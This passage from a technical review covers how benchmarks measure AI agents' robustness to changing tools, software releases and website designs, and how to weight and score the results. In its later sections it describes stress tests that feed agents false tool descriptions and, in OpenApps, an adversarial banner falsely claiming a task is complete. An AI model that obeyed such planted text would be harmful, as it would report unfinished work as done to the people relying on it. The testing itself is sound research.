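| 240, 45, 15 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 180, 60, 60 | 0.020 | 0.05 |

An equal split puts too many runs into large changes, which hardly affect the average. Splitting the runs in proportion to the weights gives a more precise average but leaves only 15 runs with large changes, so A's true success rate of 0.20 could easily be measured as 0.10 or 0.30. The split in the last row is a good compromise because it loses almost no precision in the average and halves the error at large changes.

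Optimizing the split for the average alone gains little. The best split for agent A, about 216, 66 and 18 runs, lowers the standard error only to 0.019. Drawing 300 updates at random would give a standard error of 0.022, because the number of large updates in the sample would vary by chance.

However designers split the runs, they have to apply the weights afterward. With 100 runs at each size, A would pass about 170 of 300, or 57%. That is the equal-weight score, but the airline wants the weighted score, which is 82%.

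### When the changes happen

The timing of changes matters for agents that keep notes or stored procedures between tasks. An agent that starts every task afresh should do equally well in a given version of the environment whatever changes led to it, so timing only affects how many of its tasks fall in each version.

Researchers who study data streams have defined the main patterns precisely. Let P₀ be the old distribution of requests and correct answers, let P₁ be the new one, and let the change run from time t₁ to time t₂. At any moment in between, α = (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) is the fraction of that period that has passed. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, distinguish four patterns:

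- *Sudden drift:* all requests come from P₀ until a certain moment and from P₁ afterward.
- *Gradual drift:* during the change, each request comes from P₁ with probability α and from P₀ otherwise.
- *Incremental drift:* during the change, requests come from an intermediate distribution, (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.
- *Recurring drift:* an earlier distribution returns.

Under these formulas, gradual and incremental drift are the same if the requests are independent, because choosing the new distribution with probability α and the old one otherwise, then drawing from the chosen one, is equivalent to drawing from their blend. In *Ranking and benchmarking framework for sampling algorithms on synthetic data streams*, Gáspár, Horváth and colleagues (2020) save computing time by having their generator pick one of the two distributions for each item instead of calculating the blend, and they prove that this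 shortcut is correct.

To test incremental drift separately from gradual drift, designers need intermediate versions with their own rules. For example, the airline could cut its refund window from 24 hours to 12 in either way. In a gradual change, it moves customers to the 12-hour rule a few at a time, so a customer who cancels after 14 hours gets a refund only if the airline hasn't moved them yet. In an incremental change, it shortens the window for everyone to 20 hours, then 16, then 12, so the same customer can get a refund until the last step. The gradual change tests whether an agent checks which rule applies to each customer, while the incremental change tests whether it keeps its notes up to date.

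Recurring drift tests whether an agent can reuse what it learned earlier. If the airline extends its refund window every December, an agent that overwrites its notes has to relearn the holiday rule each year. It could avoid this by storing both the regular and holiday rules with their dates.

Designers must also set how long each change takes and how often changes occur. In Gáspár and colleagues' generator, each change has a midpoint and a length, and a length of zero makes it sudden. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) varied the number of changes from 3 to 25 in streams of 500 batches, so streams with 25 changes had about 20 batches between changes.

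The interval between changes can affect the score as much as their size. If an agent fails the first 20 bookings after every update and then succeeds every time, it scores 80% with 100 bookings between updates and 98% with 1,000. A benchmark for agents that learn should therefore weight results by the time since the last change as well as by the change's size, or at least report the interval.

A comparison of sudden and gradual change is fair only if the changes are the same size. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports tests of image classifiers in two settings. One applied every type of corruption at severity 5, the maximum. The other raised the severity from 1 to 5 and lowered it to 1 again. The average severity over the nine steps of the second setting is only 2.8, so a classifier could do better there because the images are clearer, even if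 gradual change is no easier to adapt to. Comparing only the results at severity 5 would remove most of this problem.

### One change at a time or several

Testing one change at a time shows which change caused a failure. Real updates often combine several changes, and it can be hard to predict from the separate results whether a system will handle them together.

Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes, such as a vague tool description together with distracting text in the request. At the medium level, average success was 0.448 with both changes and 0.621 with only the harder one. At the heavy level, the averages were 0.200 and 0.292.

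Two changes together should lower success more than either alone, even if they don't interact, because each adds its own chance of failure. If the failures were independent, the success rate with both changes would be roughly the product of the rates with each alone. That product is about 0.55 at the medium level and 0.21 at the heavy level, based on the averages Zheng and colleagues report. The medium pairs did worse than this, which suggests that the changes made each other more harmful. The heavy pairs did about as badly as we would expect if the failures were independent. The five pairs aren't a random sample, because the researchers left out combinations that reduced success to almost zero.

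Testing every combination of operators quickly becomes impractical. Three operators, each either used or not, give eight versions including the original, but the 11 operators that Liu and colleagues used would give 2,048. Liu and colleagues estimated each operator's effect from servers that had gone through several rounds of changes, dividing any change in the score equally among the operators involved. By this method, adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points out of 10, and updating a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. But dividing the change equally can attribute it to the wrong operator. If adding a tool lowered the score by two points and updating a description had no effect, the method would attribute a one-point drop to each. Designers can check such estimates by testing each operator alone and then all of them together.

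### Which change did the damage?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues made that comparison for the function calls of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the model reads a conversation and must call the right tool, and 200 from BFCL, which mostly involve single requests. Their three drift operators edit tool descriptions, edit parameters, and add distractor tools, whose descriptions overlap with the correct tool's. The researchers designed these operators themselves and compared them with 11 entries from two companies' change logs.

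They also tested a way to repair failed calls. A program checks whether each call names an available tool, includes the required parameters and has the right structure. If not, the model receives a list of the errors and tries once more. If the call names no tool, the model first has to pick one of the available tools.

The table shows the results on DICE-BENCH for each operator alone and for all three together.

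| Change | Baseline score | Drifted score | Repaired score | Drop before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.813 | 1.3 points |
| Parameters only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.830 | 0.7 points |
| One distractor tool only | 0.757 | 0.710 | 0.817 | 4.7 points |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.813 | 5.0 points |

The distractor alone reduced the number of tasks completed by 14 out of 300, almost as much as all three changes together. Editing the descriptions reduced it by four, and editing the parameters by two. These smaller drops are hard to distinguish from noise, because the baseline varied by three tasks between runs on unchanged tools.

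The distractor was probably more harmful because every DICE-BENCH task in the sample originally offered the model exactly one tool. Adding the distractor gave the model a choice it didn't have before. Adding a 41st tool to a set of 40 might matter much less.

On BFCL, the drifted score was 0.580 and the repaired score was 0.805. The model failed 84 of the 200 tasks after the changes, including 45 it had solved before. Since it failed the other 39 both times, the baseline was at most 161 out of 200, or 0.805, and the drop was at most 22.5 points. That may be several times the drop on DICE-BENCH, but the two aren't directly comparable because BFCL was tested with the medium level of changes and DICE-BENCH with the mild level. Running both levels on both benchmarks would show how much of the gap is due to severity.

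The repair recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-BENCH tasks and 33 of the 45 BFCL tasks that the model had solved before the changes and failed after them, without breaking any call that was already correct. The second attempt alone doesn't explain this, because simply asking the model again in separate runs raised the score by only one or two points on each benchmark.

The repair helped other models less evenly. On BFCL, it raised a larger Qwen model's score from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama-4-Scout's only from 0.635 to 0.665, because Llama often failed to name any tool. The changes had lowered GPT-4o-mini's score only from 0.865 to 0.840, so there was little to recover.

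The repaired scores on DICE-BENCH are higher than the baseline partly because 10 of the 29 tasks the repair fixed were tasks the model had also failed with the original tools. A fair comparison would apply the repair to the original version too.

The choice of operators also favored the repair. Of the 67 failures on tasks that the model had solved before, 65 involved an invalid or incomplete call, which the program could detect. The researchers sampled no changes like the airline's switch from day-month to month-day dates. Such changes would have made many calls valid but wrong, and the program would not have caught them.

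Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, found a different pattern when they made one change at a time to the information an agent receives. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, they compared 67 edits to tools, ranked from small to large:

| Edit | Number of tests | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool's description with a false one | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Remove a permitted value from a parameter | 6 | 16.7 points |
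| Add a fake tool | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |

The smallest edit had the largest effect, and adding a tool had the smallest. The drops were net losses of four, one, one and one tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence by itself. Xu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for it, which is that a false description gives the agent no error message or other hint that anything is wrong.

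The two studies are compatible because they made different changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept their descriptions accurate apart from outdated examples and marketing language, whereas Xu and colleagues made theirs false. The added tools also differed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used distractors that resembled the correct tool, while Xu and colleagues' example is a tool for compressing folders, which an agent can ignore if its task doesn't involve compression.

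Size alone is therefore not enough to define a drift distribution. Designers need a share q(k, m) for each kind of change k at each size m, and the score becomes

score = Σ q(k, m) × a(k, m),

with the sum running over every combination of kind and size. A benchmark that fills its "medium" level with distractor tools and one that fills it with false descriptions could give the same agent very different scores, even if both use the same number of edits.

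## Matching sampled changes to real ones

Even if a drift distribution assigns an exact probability to every change, the updates sampled from it may be ones that developers rarely make. If the airline adds a tool every month but renames a parameter once in five years, a benchmark with equal numbers of both changes is a poor predictor of how the booking agent will handle the next update.

Designers can make the sample more realistic in two ways. They can replay real changes by running the same tasks on several past versions of a website or program, or they can invent changes and weight each kind by how often developers make it. Replay includes details that nobody would think to invent, but it requires old versions that still run or can be rebuilt. Weighting works for any tool, but it requires accurate counts of real changes, and the invented changes have to resemble the ones counted.

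### Rebuilding websites from the past

Ishmam and Marino's *TimeWarp* recreates web designs from different periods. It has three websites, an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Running each of the 231 goals in all six designs gives 1,386 tasks. Five of the designs imitate periods between about 2000 and 2025, and the sixth is a plain one that belongs to no period. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. In the newest version of the news site, users must click an icon before typing a search, and the newest version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

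The researchers reserve 128 goals for training and test agents on the other 103. People had a 97.1% success rate in every design, so the redesigns didn't make the tasks harder for them. The table shows the success rate (%) of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, when given either the page's code or a screenshot with numbered labels on the page's elements.

| What the model receives | Design 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (newest) | 6 (plain) |
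|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Labeled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

The gap between the best and worst design is 7.4 points with code and 18.8 points with labeled screenshots. Ishmam and Marino conclude that visual agents are more vulnerable to redesigns. That holds for both Qwen vision models they tested, but Gemma-3 12B's gap was nearly the same with code (7.2 points) as with labeled screenshots (7.4). With unlabeled screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B had a gap of only one point because it failed almost every task in every design.

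A redesign can also hurt one agent and help another. In the table, the model's score fell 7.4 points between the oldest and newest designs when it read the code, and rose 11.6 points when it looked at the screen.

Training on a single design made agents more brittle. The next table gives the success rates of Qwen3-4B, a text model, before and after training.

| Designs used in training | Design 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
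|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

After training on the oldest design alone, the model succeeded less often on each more modern design, with success rates of 23.0%, 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% from oldest to newest. Training had raised its success rate by one percentage point on the oldest design and lowered it by nine on the newest. This is the study's best evidence that larger changes do more harm, but only one of the three models declined steadily. A Llama model trained the same way scored 12.0% on the third design and 17.8% on the fourth, and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B scored about the same on designs two to four. All three models did worst on the newest historical design.

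Training on five designs worked much better than training on design 1 alone, even on the sixth design, which neither model had seen. Variety probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because five designs normally supply about five times as many examples. The model trained on five designs led by 8.7 points on design 1, where variety shouldn't be necessary, and by 16.8 points on design 6.

### Newer software can be easier to use

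*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) tests agents on real software releases instead of rebuilt versions. Its benchmark, Deskif-Bench, has 255 tasks in six desktop programs, including the mapping program QGIS, the 3D program Blender, and LibreOffice's Writer and Impress. The researchers installed four releases of each program and kept the tasks, agents and checkers fixed. The agents wrote code that called each program's functions, without using the screen.

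Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each attempted tasks in all six programs, which gives 12 series of results. In all 12, the model had a higher success rate on the program's newest release than on its oldest. In QGIS, Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%. In Impress, which makes slides, Haiku rose from 33% to 52% and DeepSeek from 40% to 58%. These rates count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

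The pattern is unlikely to be luck, even though the 12 comparisons aren't independent. Both models faced the same tasks and releases, and Writer and Impress belong to the same software package. If old and new releases were equally easy, and each of the five packages counted once, the newest release would come out ahead in all five with a probability of 1 in 32. Treating all 12 comparisons as independent would lower that to 1 in 4,096.

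Wu and colleagues trace part of the gain to specific improvements. One task was to make a map that colors countries by GDP in equal intervals. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to construct eleven classes by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that creates the classes from a given interval width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns. Between those releases, the toolbox grew from 272 to 440 operations, and the average description became 20% longer.

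The two models benefited in different ways. On the QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, it needed an average of 30.4 operations in the oldest release and 21.2 in the newest. DeepSeek used about as many operations as before but spent 31% fewer turns finding out what the program could do.

The choice of tasks may favor new releases. Wu and colleagues dropped any task that was impossible in one of the four releases, which makes the comparison fair but excludes cases where developers removed a feature. They also based new tasks on tutorials and online discussions, and if most of those describe recent releases, the tasks will suit recent releases.

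The agents also had no notes from earlier releases to mislead them. An agent that had spent a year with QGIS 3.10 might do worse after the same upgrade. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes a way to measure this. One agent gains experience with a tool's current version and another with an earlier version, then both work on the current one. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each with two versions that differ in a single detail. In one example, the calendar stores an event without its participants, and its response doesn't show that they are missing. Running the same comparison on real releases would separate the benefit of a better interface from the harm of outdated experience.

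### Why harmful changes alone mislead

Designers of drift tests usually choose changes they expect to cause failures. Results from Deskif-Bench suggest that these changes are a biased sample of ordinary updates.

Suppose the airline's agent completes 80% of bookings. Of the next 100 updates, 20 lower its success to 60%, 60 have no effect, and 20 raise it to 88%. The average after an update is then

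0.2 × 60% + 0.6 × 80% + 0.2 × 88% = 77.6%,

a drop of 2.4 points. A benchmark that sampled only the harmful updates would report a drop of 20.

Sampling harmful changes is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, as long as nobody treats the result as a forecast. The average drop of 2.4 points can also mislead, because one update in five causes a 20-point drop for the airline. Designers should report how often updates help, hurt or make no difference, and the average size of the gains and losses.

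Benchmark designers can avoid much of the bias by choosing versions without regard to their effects. Wu and colleagues used the newest release of each program and earlier releases spaced roughly evenly in time. Ishmam and Marino looked for turning points in each site's design, which suits a study of large changes but exaggerates how much an agent would see a site change from one month to the next.

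### What past versions leave out

Rebuilt websites are approximations. Ishmam and Marino found no archived article pages from Wikipedia's 2001 design, so they inferred the article template from the main page. They checked their designs by measuring 246 pages and found that features such as layouts that adapt to small screens appear in the right historical order. But some of the variation they report comes from a sixth, plain design that isn't historical. The number of links, buttons and other controls on a shop page varies eightfold across all six designs, but only by a factor of 1.7 across the five historical ones.

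Running the original software avoids these errors, but old versions often no longer work. Liu and colleagues gave up on replay for that reason when they studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) had more success in *SchemaCaps* by installing each release with the supporting software available on its publication date. Of the 657 releases they sampled, 604 (92%) started and listed their tools. A server that can list its tools may still fail when an agent uses them, but the method could make replay possible for many servers.

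Past versions may also appear in the model's training data. A model released in 2026 was probably trained on manuals, code and forum posts about most of the QGIS releases in Deskif-Bench, so its success on them doesn't show how it would handle a release that nobody had written about when its training ended. The pattern is partly reversed for old websites, because a current model's training data probably includes more pages like the newest design than like the oldest. Designers can add a release that came out after the model's training data ends, and replace it when they test newer models.

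Finally, the future may bring changes that have no precedent. Developers made the releases in Deskif-Bench for people, but they are starting to build interfaces for agents. Wu and colleagues generated an agent interface for each of eight programs and ran DeepSeek on 368 tasks. It solved 68.5% with the programs' own functions and 74.5% with the new interfaces. With interfaces from another generator, CLI-Anything, it solved only 17.4%, and it failed almost always because a necessary command was missing. Switching from the programs' own functions to CLI-Anything would have lowered success by 51 percentage points, and a designer could not have anticipated that switch from the programs' release histories.

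### What 11 change-log entries can establish

Designers who invent changes need to know which kinds are common, and they can look for them in companies' change logs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their drift operators with 11 entries that Notion and Stripe published between 2022 and 2026. Six entries directly matched the operators that edit descriptions and parameters. Three, in which a company added or merged neighboring tools, were close to the operator that adds distractor tools. The other two were larger restructurings, which the researchers had excluded from their test.

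The comparison shows that companies make changes like these, but not how often. Even if the 11 entries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that matches directly would run from 28% to 79%. For large restructurings, which the test omits, it would run from 5% to 48%, so they could be rare or make up nearly half of all changes. A kind of change that makes up 10% of the total would be missing from 11 random entries 31% of the time.

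The researchers don't explain how they chose the entries. If they looked for ones that resembled their operators, their selection produced part of the match. They describe the operators as a simple model of common changes rather than a measured distribution, which is fair given the evidence. Estimating a share to within five percentage points would take about 400 randomly chosen entries, and that sample would still miss changes that companies never announce.

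### Larger counts of real changes

Ameur and colleagues compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The later releases added 907 tools. Among tools present in both releases of a pair, they found 1,197 changes to the schema, the formal list of a tool's parameters and permitted values, and another 807 changes that affected the description but not the schema.

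Of the 1,197 schema changes, 580 left every old call valid and 617 made at least one invalid. The second number probably overstates the damage. If a tool lowers its maximum number of search results from 1,000 to 500, calls asking for more than 500 become invalid, but an agent that always asks for 20 is unaffected.

Ameur and colleagues warn that their counts don't estimate a rate for all MCP servers. Popular third-party servers produced 1,110 of the schema changes, or nearly five per pair of releases, while the official reference servers averaged about one per four pairs. One developer's decision can also count as many changes, as when a server for controlling mobile devices gained the same two parameters on 37 of its tools.

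Liu and colleagues cover more servers (515, across 9,273 versions). They found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. In published packages, developers mostly edited tool descriptions and added tools, whereas on servers that a company hosts online, they more often adjusted parameters. A designer who takes weights from one source could therefore get the mix of changes wrong for the other.

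Hosted servers also failed often. Of those that Liu and colleagues checked every week, 72.7% worked in the first week and 52.0% in the twelfth. Benchmarks usually leave out tools that don't respond, but a server that stops responding may be one of the most likely changes for an agent in use.

Public records miss some changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that 40.6% of MCP servers with several registered versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so its records don't show changes in how a tool behaves. Comparing schemas wouldn't show them either if the schema stayed the same. All of these counts could therefore miss the airline's switch from day-month to month-day dates.

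Research on ordinary software goes back further, but its findings are less consistent. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) cites a study of Java libraries in which 28% of interface changes were breaking. For public web services, *Continuous API Evolution in Heterogenous Enterprise Software Systems* (2021) cites a finding that most changes are compatible, such as added fields. Ameur and colleagues, using a strict standard, found that 52% of schema changes in MCP servers were incompatible. These results probably differ partly because the studies define compatibility differently, so applying a rate from one kind of software to another would be risky.

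Older studies support the emphasis on interface drift. *Web API Fragility* (2014) reports that more than 80% of the breaking changes in five case studies were refactorings, in which developers reorganize code without meaning to change what it does. Another study sorted 256 changed elements from five web services into 16 patterns, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in *A Responsive Framework for Research Portals Data using Semantic Web Technology* (2023). That is an average of only 16 elements per pattern, so the list is more useful for choosing operators than for weighting them.

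The pace of change also varies. The 17 people interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* said they normally make breaking changes only every three to six months, to give other teams time to prepare. Ameur and colleagues describe MCP servers as getting new releases every few days. An agent using these servers has less time to learn each version.

### What broken test scripts reveal

Companies test their websites with scripts that click and type automatically, and these scripts break when the pages change. *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Tonella, 2016) reports 1,065 breakages across 453 versions of popular web applications. About 74% of them involved locators, which scripts use to find buttons and fields.

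Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, turned tasks from Mind2Web into scripts for 120 real websites. They ran the scripts on the current sites and repaired some that failed. Within six months, 81.7% of the repaired scripts had broken again. Pan and colleagues found that only 12% of the Mind2Web tasks they tried no longer applied after about a year. The samples differ, and scripts that have broken once probably come from sites that change often, but the gap is so large that websites must rearrange their pages far more often than they remove what a task needs.

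But broken scripts are a poor measure of how often an agent will fail. A script that finds a button by its internal code fails when that code changes, even if the button looks the same, while an agent that reads the label may still work. Some scripts also fail because a page loads slowly or a menu disappears too early. Designers can use these studies to learn which parts of a page change, but they should test the effect on agents separately.

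### Reweighting the results

The table lists weights calculated from Ameur and colleagues' counts next to the drops that Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-9B on DICE-BENCH when they made one kind of change at a time.

| Kind of change | Real changes | Share | Closest invented change | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 907 | 31% | Add a distractor tool | 4.7 points |
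| New description only | 807 | 28% | Edit descriptions | 1.3 points |
| New schema | 1,197 | 41% | Edit parameters | 0.7 points |

The weighted average drop is 0.31 × 4.7 + 0.28 × 1.3 + 0.41 × 0.7, or about 2.1 points. With equal weights it would be 2.2, so weighting by the counts makes almost no difference here.

How well the invented changes match real ones matters much more than the exact weights. The invented distractor tools resemble the correct tool, but many real additions do something unrelated. If new tools had no effect on the agent, the weighted drop would be only 0.65 points. Before refining the weights, a designer should therefore sample real additions and measure how closely they resemble the tools that agents already use.

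The table also omits removed tools, which the study by Liu and colleagues suggests are common. Leaving out a kind of change and rescaling the other weights means assuming that the agent handles it as well as the rest. Giving a range is safer. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on the tested kinds, which make up nine out of 11 real changes (82%). Its overall success rate could be from 65%, if it always fails on the untested kinds, to 84%, if it always succeeds on them.

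Weights from past counts can go out of date too. Suppose descriptions, new tools and parameters made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the airline's changes last year, and 30%, 40% and 30% this year. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. The error from using last year's weights can't exceed this distance multiplied by the gap between the agent's best and worst success rates. If those rates are 90% and 60%, the score is off by at most 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If the agent handles all three kinds equally well, the old weights cause no error.

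### Changes that should make no difference

A realistic sample also needs changes that don't matter. If the airline corrects a spelling mistake in a tool's description, the booking agent should carry on as before. An agent that throws away its notes after every edit might do well in a test with only serious changes but waste a lot of time in practice.

DriftBench, the benchmark in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, tests for such false alarms. It has 880 cases in which a system must decide whether an agent's stored procedure, or skill, is out of date. Of these, 107 use real changes from software registries and change logs, and 174 use changes invented by a language model. The remaining 599 are harmless. In 49 of them nothing changes, in 300 only the formatting changes, and in 250 the change is to a value the skill doesn't depend on, such as a version number in a comment.

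One simple monitor that checks every web address, version number and setting in a skill gave false alarms in 40% of harmless cases. SkillGuard, the researchers' system, first identifies which of these details the skill depends on. It gave no false alarms in any of the 599 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 0.6%.

Those rates matter because most updates are probably harmless to any given skill. If only five of 100 updates made a skill outdated, the simple monitor, which detects 30% of real problems, would catch one or two of the five and raise 38 false alarms. SkillGuard detects 76% with the best of five language models, so it would catch about four and raise at most one false alarm. A benchmark without harmless cases would show the difference in detection but not the 38 false alarms.

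SkillGuard did less well in a live test on 49 skills, where it wasn't told what had changed. It found 12 of the 22 outdated skills (55%). It also flagged two of the other 27, although a later review judged both alarms justified. The lower detection rate doesn't show that real changes are harder to recognize than invented ones, because SkillGuard also had to find evidence of each change itself.

### Do invented changes predict real ones?

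Even a well-weighted set of invented changes is useful only if agents that cope with them also cope with real ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested this assumption with 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as blur or digital noise, and others were natural, such as newly collected photographs.

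Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to do better on changed ones, so the researchers asked whether each classifier handled the changes better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call this extra accuracy effective robustness. Classifiers that had it for artificial changes often had little or none for natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy between ordinary and changed images.

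The same measure would work for agents. Suppose agents that complete 80% of bookings before an update typically complete 70% after a real one. A new agent, trained to handle renamed parameters, also completes 80% before an update and 79% after an invented renaming. If it completes 70% after a real update, its training has given it no effective robustness to real change.

The recent evidence on agents is indirect. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* used a set of text patterns to find the details that a skill depends on. The patterns detected 78% of the real changes but only 33% of the invented ones, up from 45% and 13% with an earlier, smaller set. The invented changes were harder to detect, but the same improvement to the patterns helped with both kinds.

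But the real changes came from places such as Docker Hub and GitHub Actions, where version numbers have a standard form, and the larger set included patterns for those forms. The real changes also covered only five of the eight types in the invented set. Real examples aren't necessarily representative, because researchers collect the ones that are easiest to find.

Liu and colleagues report that their invented updates closely resemble real ones in meaning. That supports their choice of operators, but updates with similar meanings can still affect an agent differently. The invented updates lowered the scores of most models tested, while the real releases in Deskif-Bench raised the scores of both models tested there. The benchmarks use different software and tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that invented changes are too harsh, but it is a good reason to check whether they are.

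None of these studies tests the same group of agents on both invented and real changes to the same software. Deskif-Bench could support such a test, because its old releases still run. Researchers could apply invented changes to QGIS 3.10, run the same tasks there and in QGIS 3.22, and check whether the agents that do better than expected on one also do so on the other. They should leave out agents that trained on the invented changes, or report them separately. They would also need a fairly large group of agents, because with only seven, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

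## Computing a robustness score and its uncertainty

Designers run the same tasks in the original environment and in one or more changed versions, and record which tasks each agent passes or fails in each version. They can compute a robustness score from these results in several ways, and the choice of method can affect which agent looks most robust. They also have to estimate how much of the result is due to chance, because an agent's score can change even when its environment doesn't.

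### What each score hides

Suppose an update lowers one agent's success rate from 0.80 to 0.64 and another's from 0.30 to 0.27. The first agent loses 16 percentage points and retains 80% of its baseline score, while the second loses three points and retains 90%. The second looks more robust by both measures, but the first still solves more than twice as many tasks, so an airline should choose the first.

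A low baseline also makes the retained share less precise. With 100 tasks, one extra pass after the update adds 1.25 percentage points to the first agent's retained share and 3.3 to the second's.

| Score | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted score | Success rate on the changed versions | Whether the agent failed because of the change or was weak already |
| Absolute drop | Baseline score minus drifted score | How many tasks the agent still solves |
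| Share of baseline retained | Drifted score divided by baseline score | How low the baseline was |
| Best-to-worst range | Highest version score minus lowest | Whether the changes helped or hurt |
| Worst case | Lowest result over all versions | How common the worst version is |
| Area under the curve | Average success over a range of magnitudes | At what magnitude the agent starts to fail |

"Worst case" has two meanings. Some designers report the version with the lowest average score. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) instead takes the worst result for each task. With N tasks and M changes, and with s(i, m) equal to 1 if the agent passes task i under change m and 0 if it fails, the formulas are

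average success = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ s(i, m)

worst-case success = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ s(i, m).

An agent that passes only the first half of the tasks in one version and only the second half in another scores 50% in its worst version, but its worst-case success by this formula is 0.

Scoring each task by its worst result penalizes bad luck, as does searching for the most harmful change. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) therefore compares each model's robustness score with that of a random baseline. The models beat this baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and by 63 points on BoolQ, so chance can't explain their robustness on these datasets.

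Computing the area under the curve requires results at several magnitudes. Gupta defines four levels of rewording, from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. Level 0.1 swaps in synonyms, 0.2 adds reordering and distracting text, and 0.3 adds paraphrases and corrections. Suppose one agent scores 0.80, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.50 at these levels and another scores 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68. If we join the points with straight lines, both curves have an average height of 0.70, although the first agent's score falls sharply at the heaviest level and the second's hardly changes. Designers should therefore publish the curve as well as the area. The area also depends on the spacing of the levels, which in Gupta's scheme comes from weights that the designer assigns to the edits.

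### Eight versions of the same apps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Researchers can change the apps' appearance and content by editing a settings file. The team tested eight versions. One was the default, three changed the appearance (a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read font), and four changed the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial descriptions). One adversarial description was a banner stating that the task was complete.

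Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. An agent passed only if the complete final state of the apps matched the target, so any run with extra changes failed.

In the best-known result, the average success of Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. But those figures exclude the tasks that Kimi-VL did not solve in any version. Over all 15 tasks, its success ranged from 29% to 2%. Excluding the unsolved tasks multiplies every version's score by the same factor, so the gap between the best and worst versions grows from 27 to 59 percentage points while their ratio stays about the same. The exclusion also means each agent's range covers a different set of tasks.

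The table shows the success rates (%) over all tasks for the six models in the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Default | Dark | Black and white | Hard font | German | Long | Misleading | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
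| Kimi-VL | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
| LLaVA | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4o's scores have a range of six points, but it scored lowest on the default version, so none of the seven changes lowered its score. LLaVA's range is even smaller, at four points, because it failed almost everything.

The success rate of UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, fell from 41% to 5% when the apps switched to a dark theme. In a separate test, the dark theme lowered its success rate from 69% to 6% at a resolution of 1920 × 1080, but only from 63% to 61% at 1280 × 720. The large drop therefore depended on both theme and resolution, and a tester who used only the lower resolution would have missed it.

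Some changes altered an agent's behavior without lowering its score. Qwen2.5-VL opened an irrelevant app in 3% of default runs and in 40% to 45% of runs with long or adversarial descriptions. Yet it completed slightly more tasks with those descriptions.

Ullrich and colleagues also measured how much each task's results varied between runs. They calculated the standard deviation within a single version and then across all versions together. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across all versions was more than twice that within a single version. They conclude that testing in one fixed version overestimates reliability.

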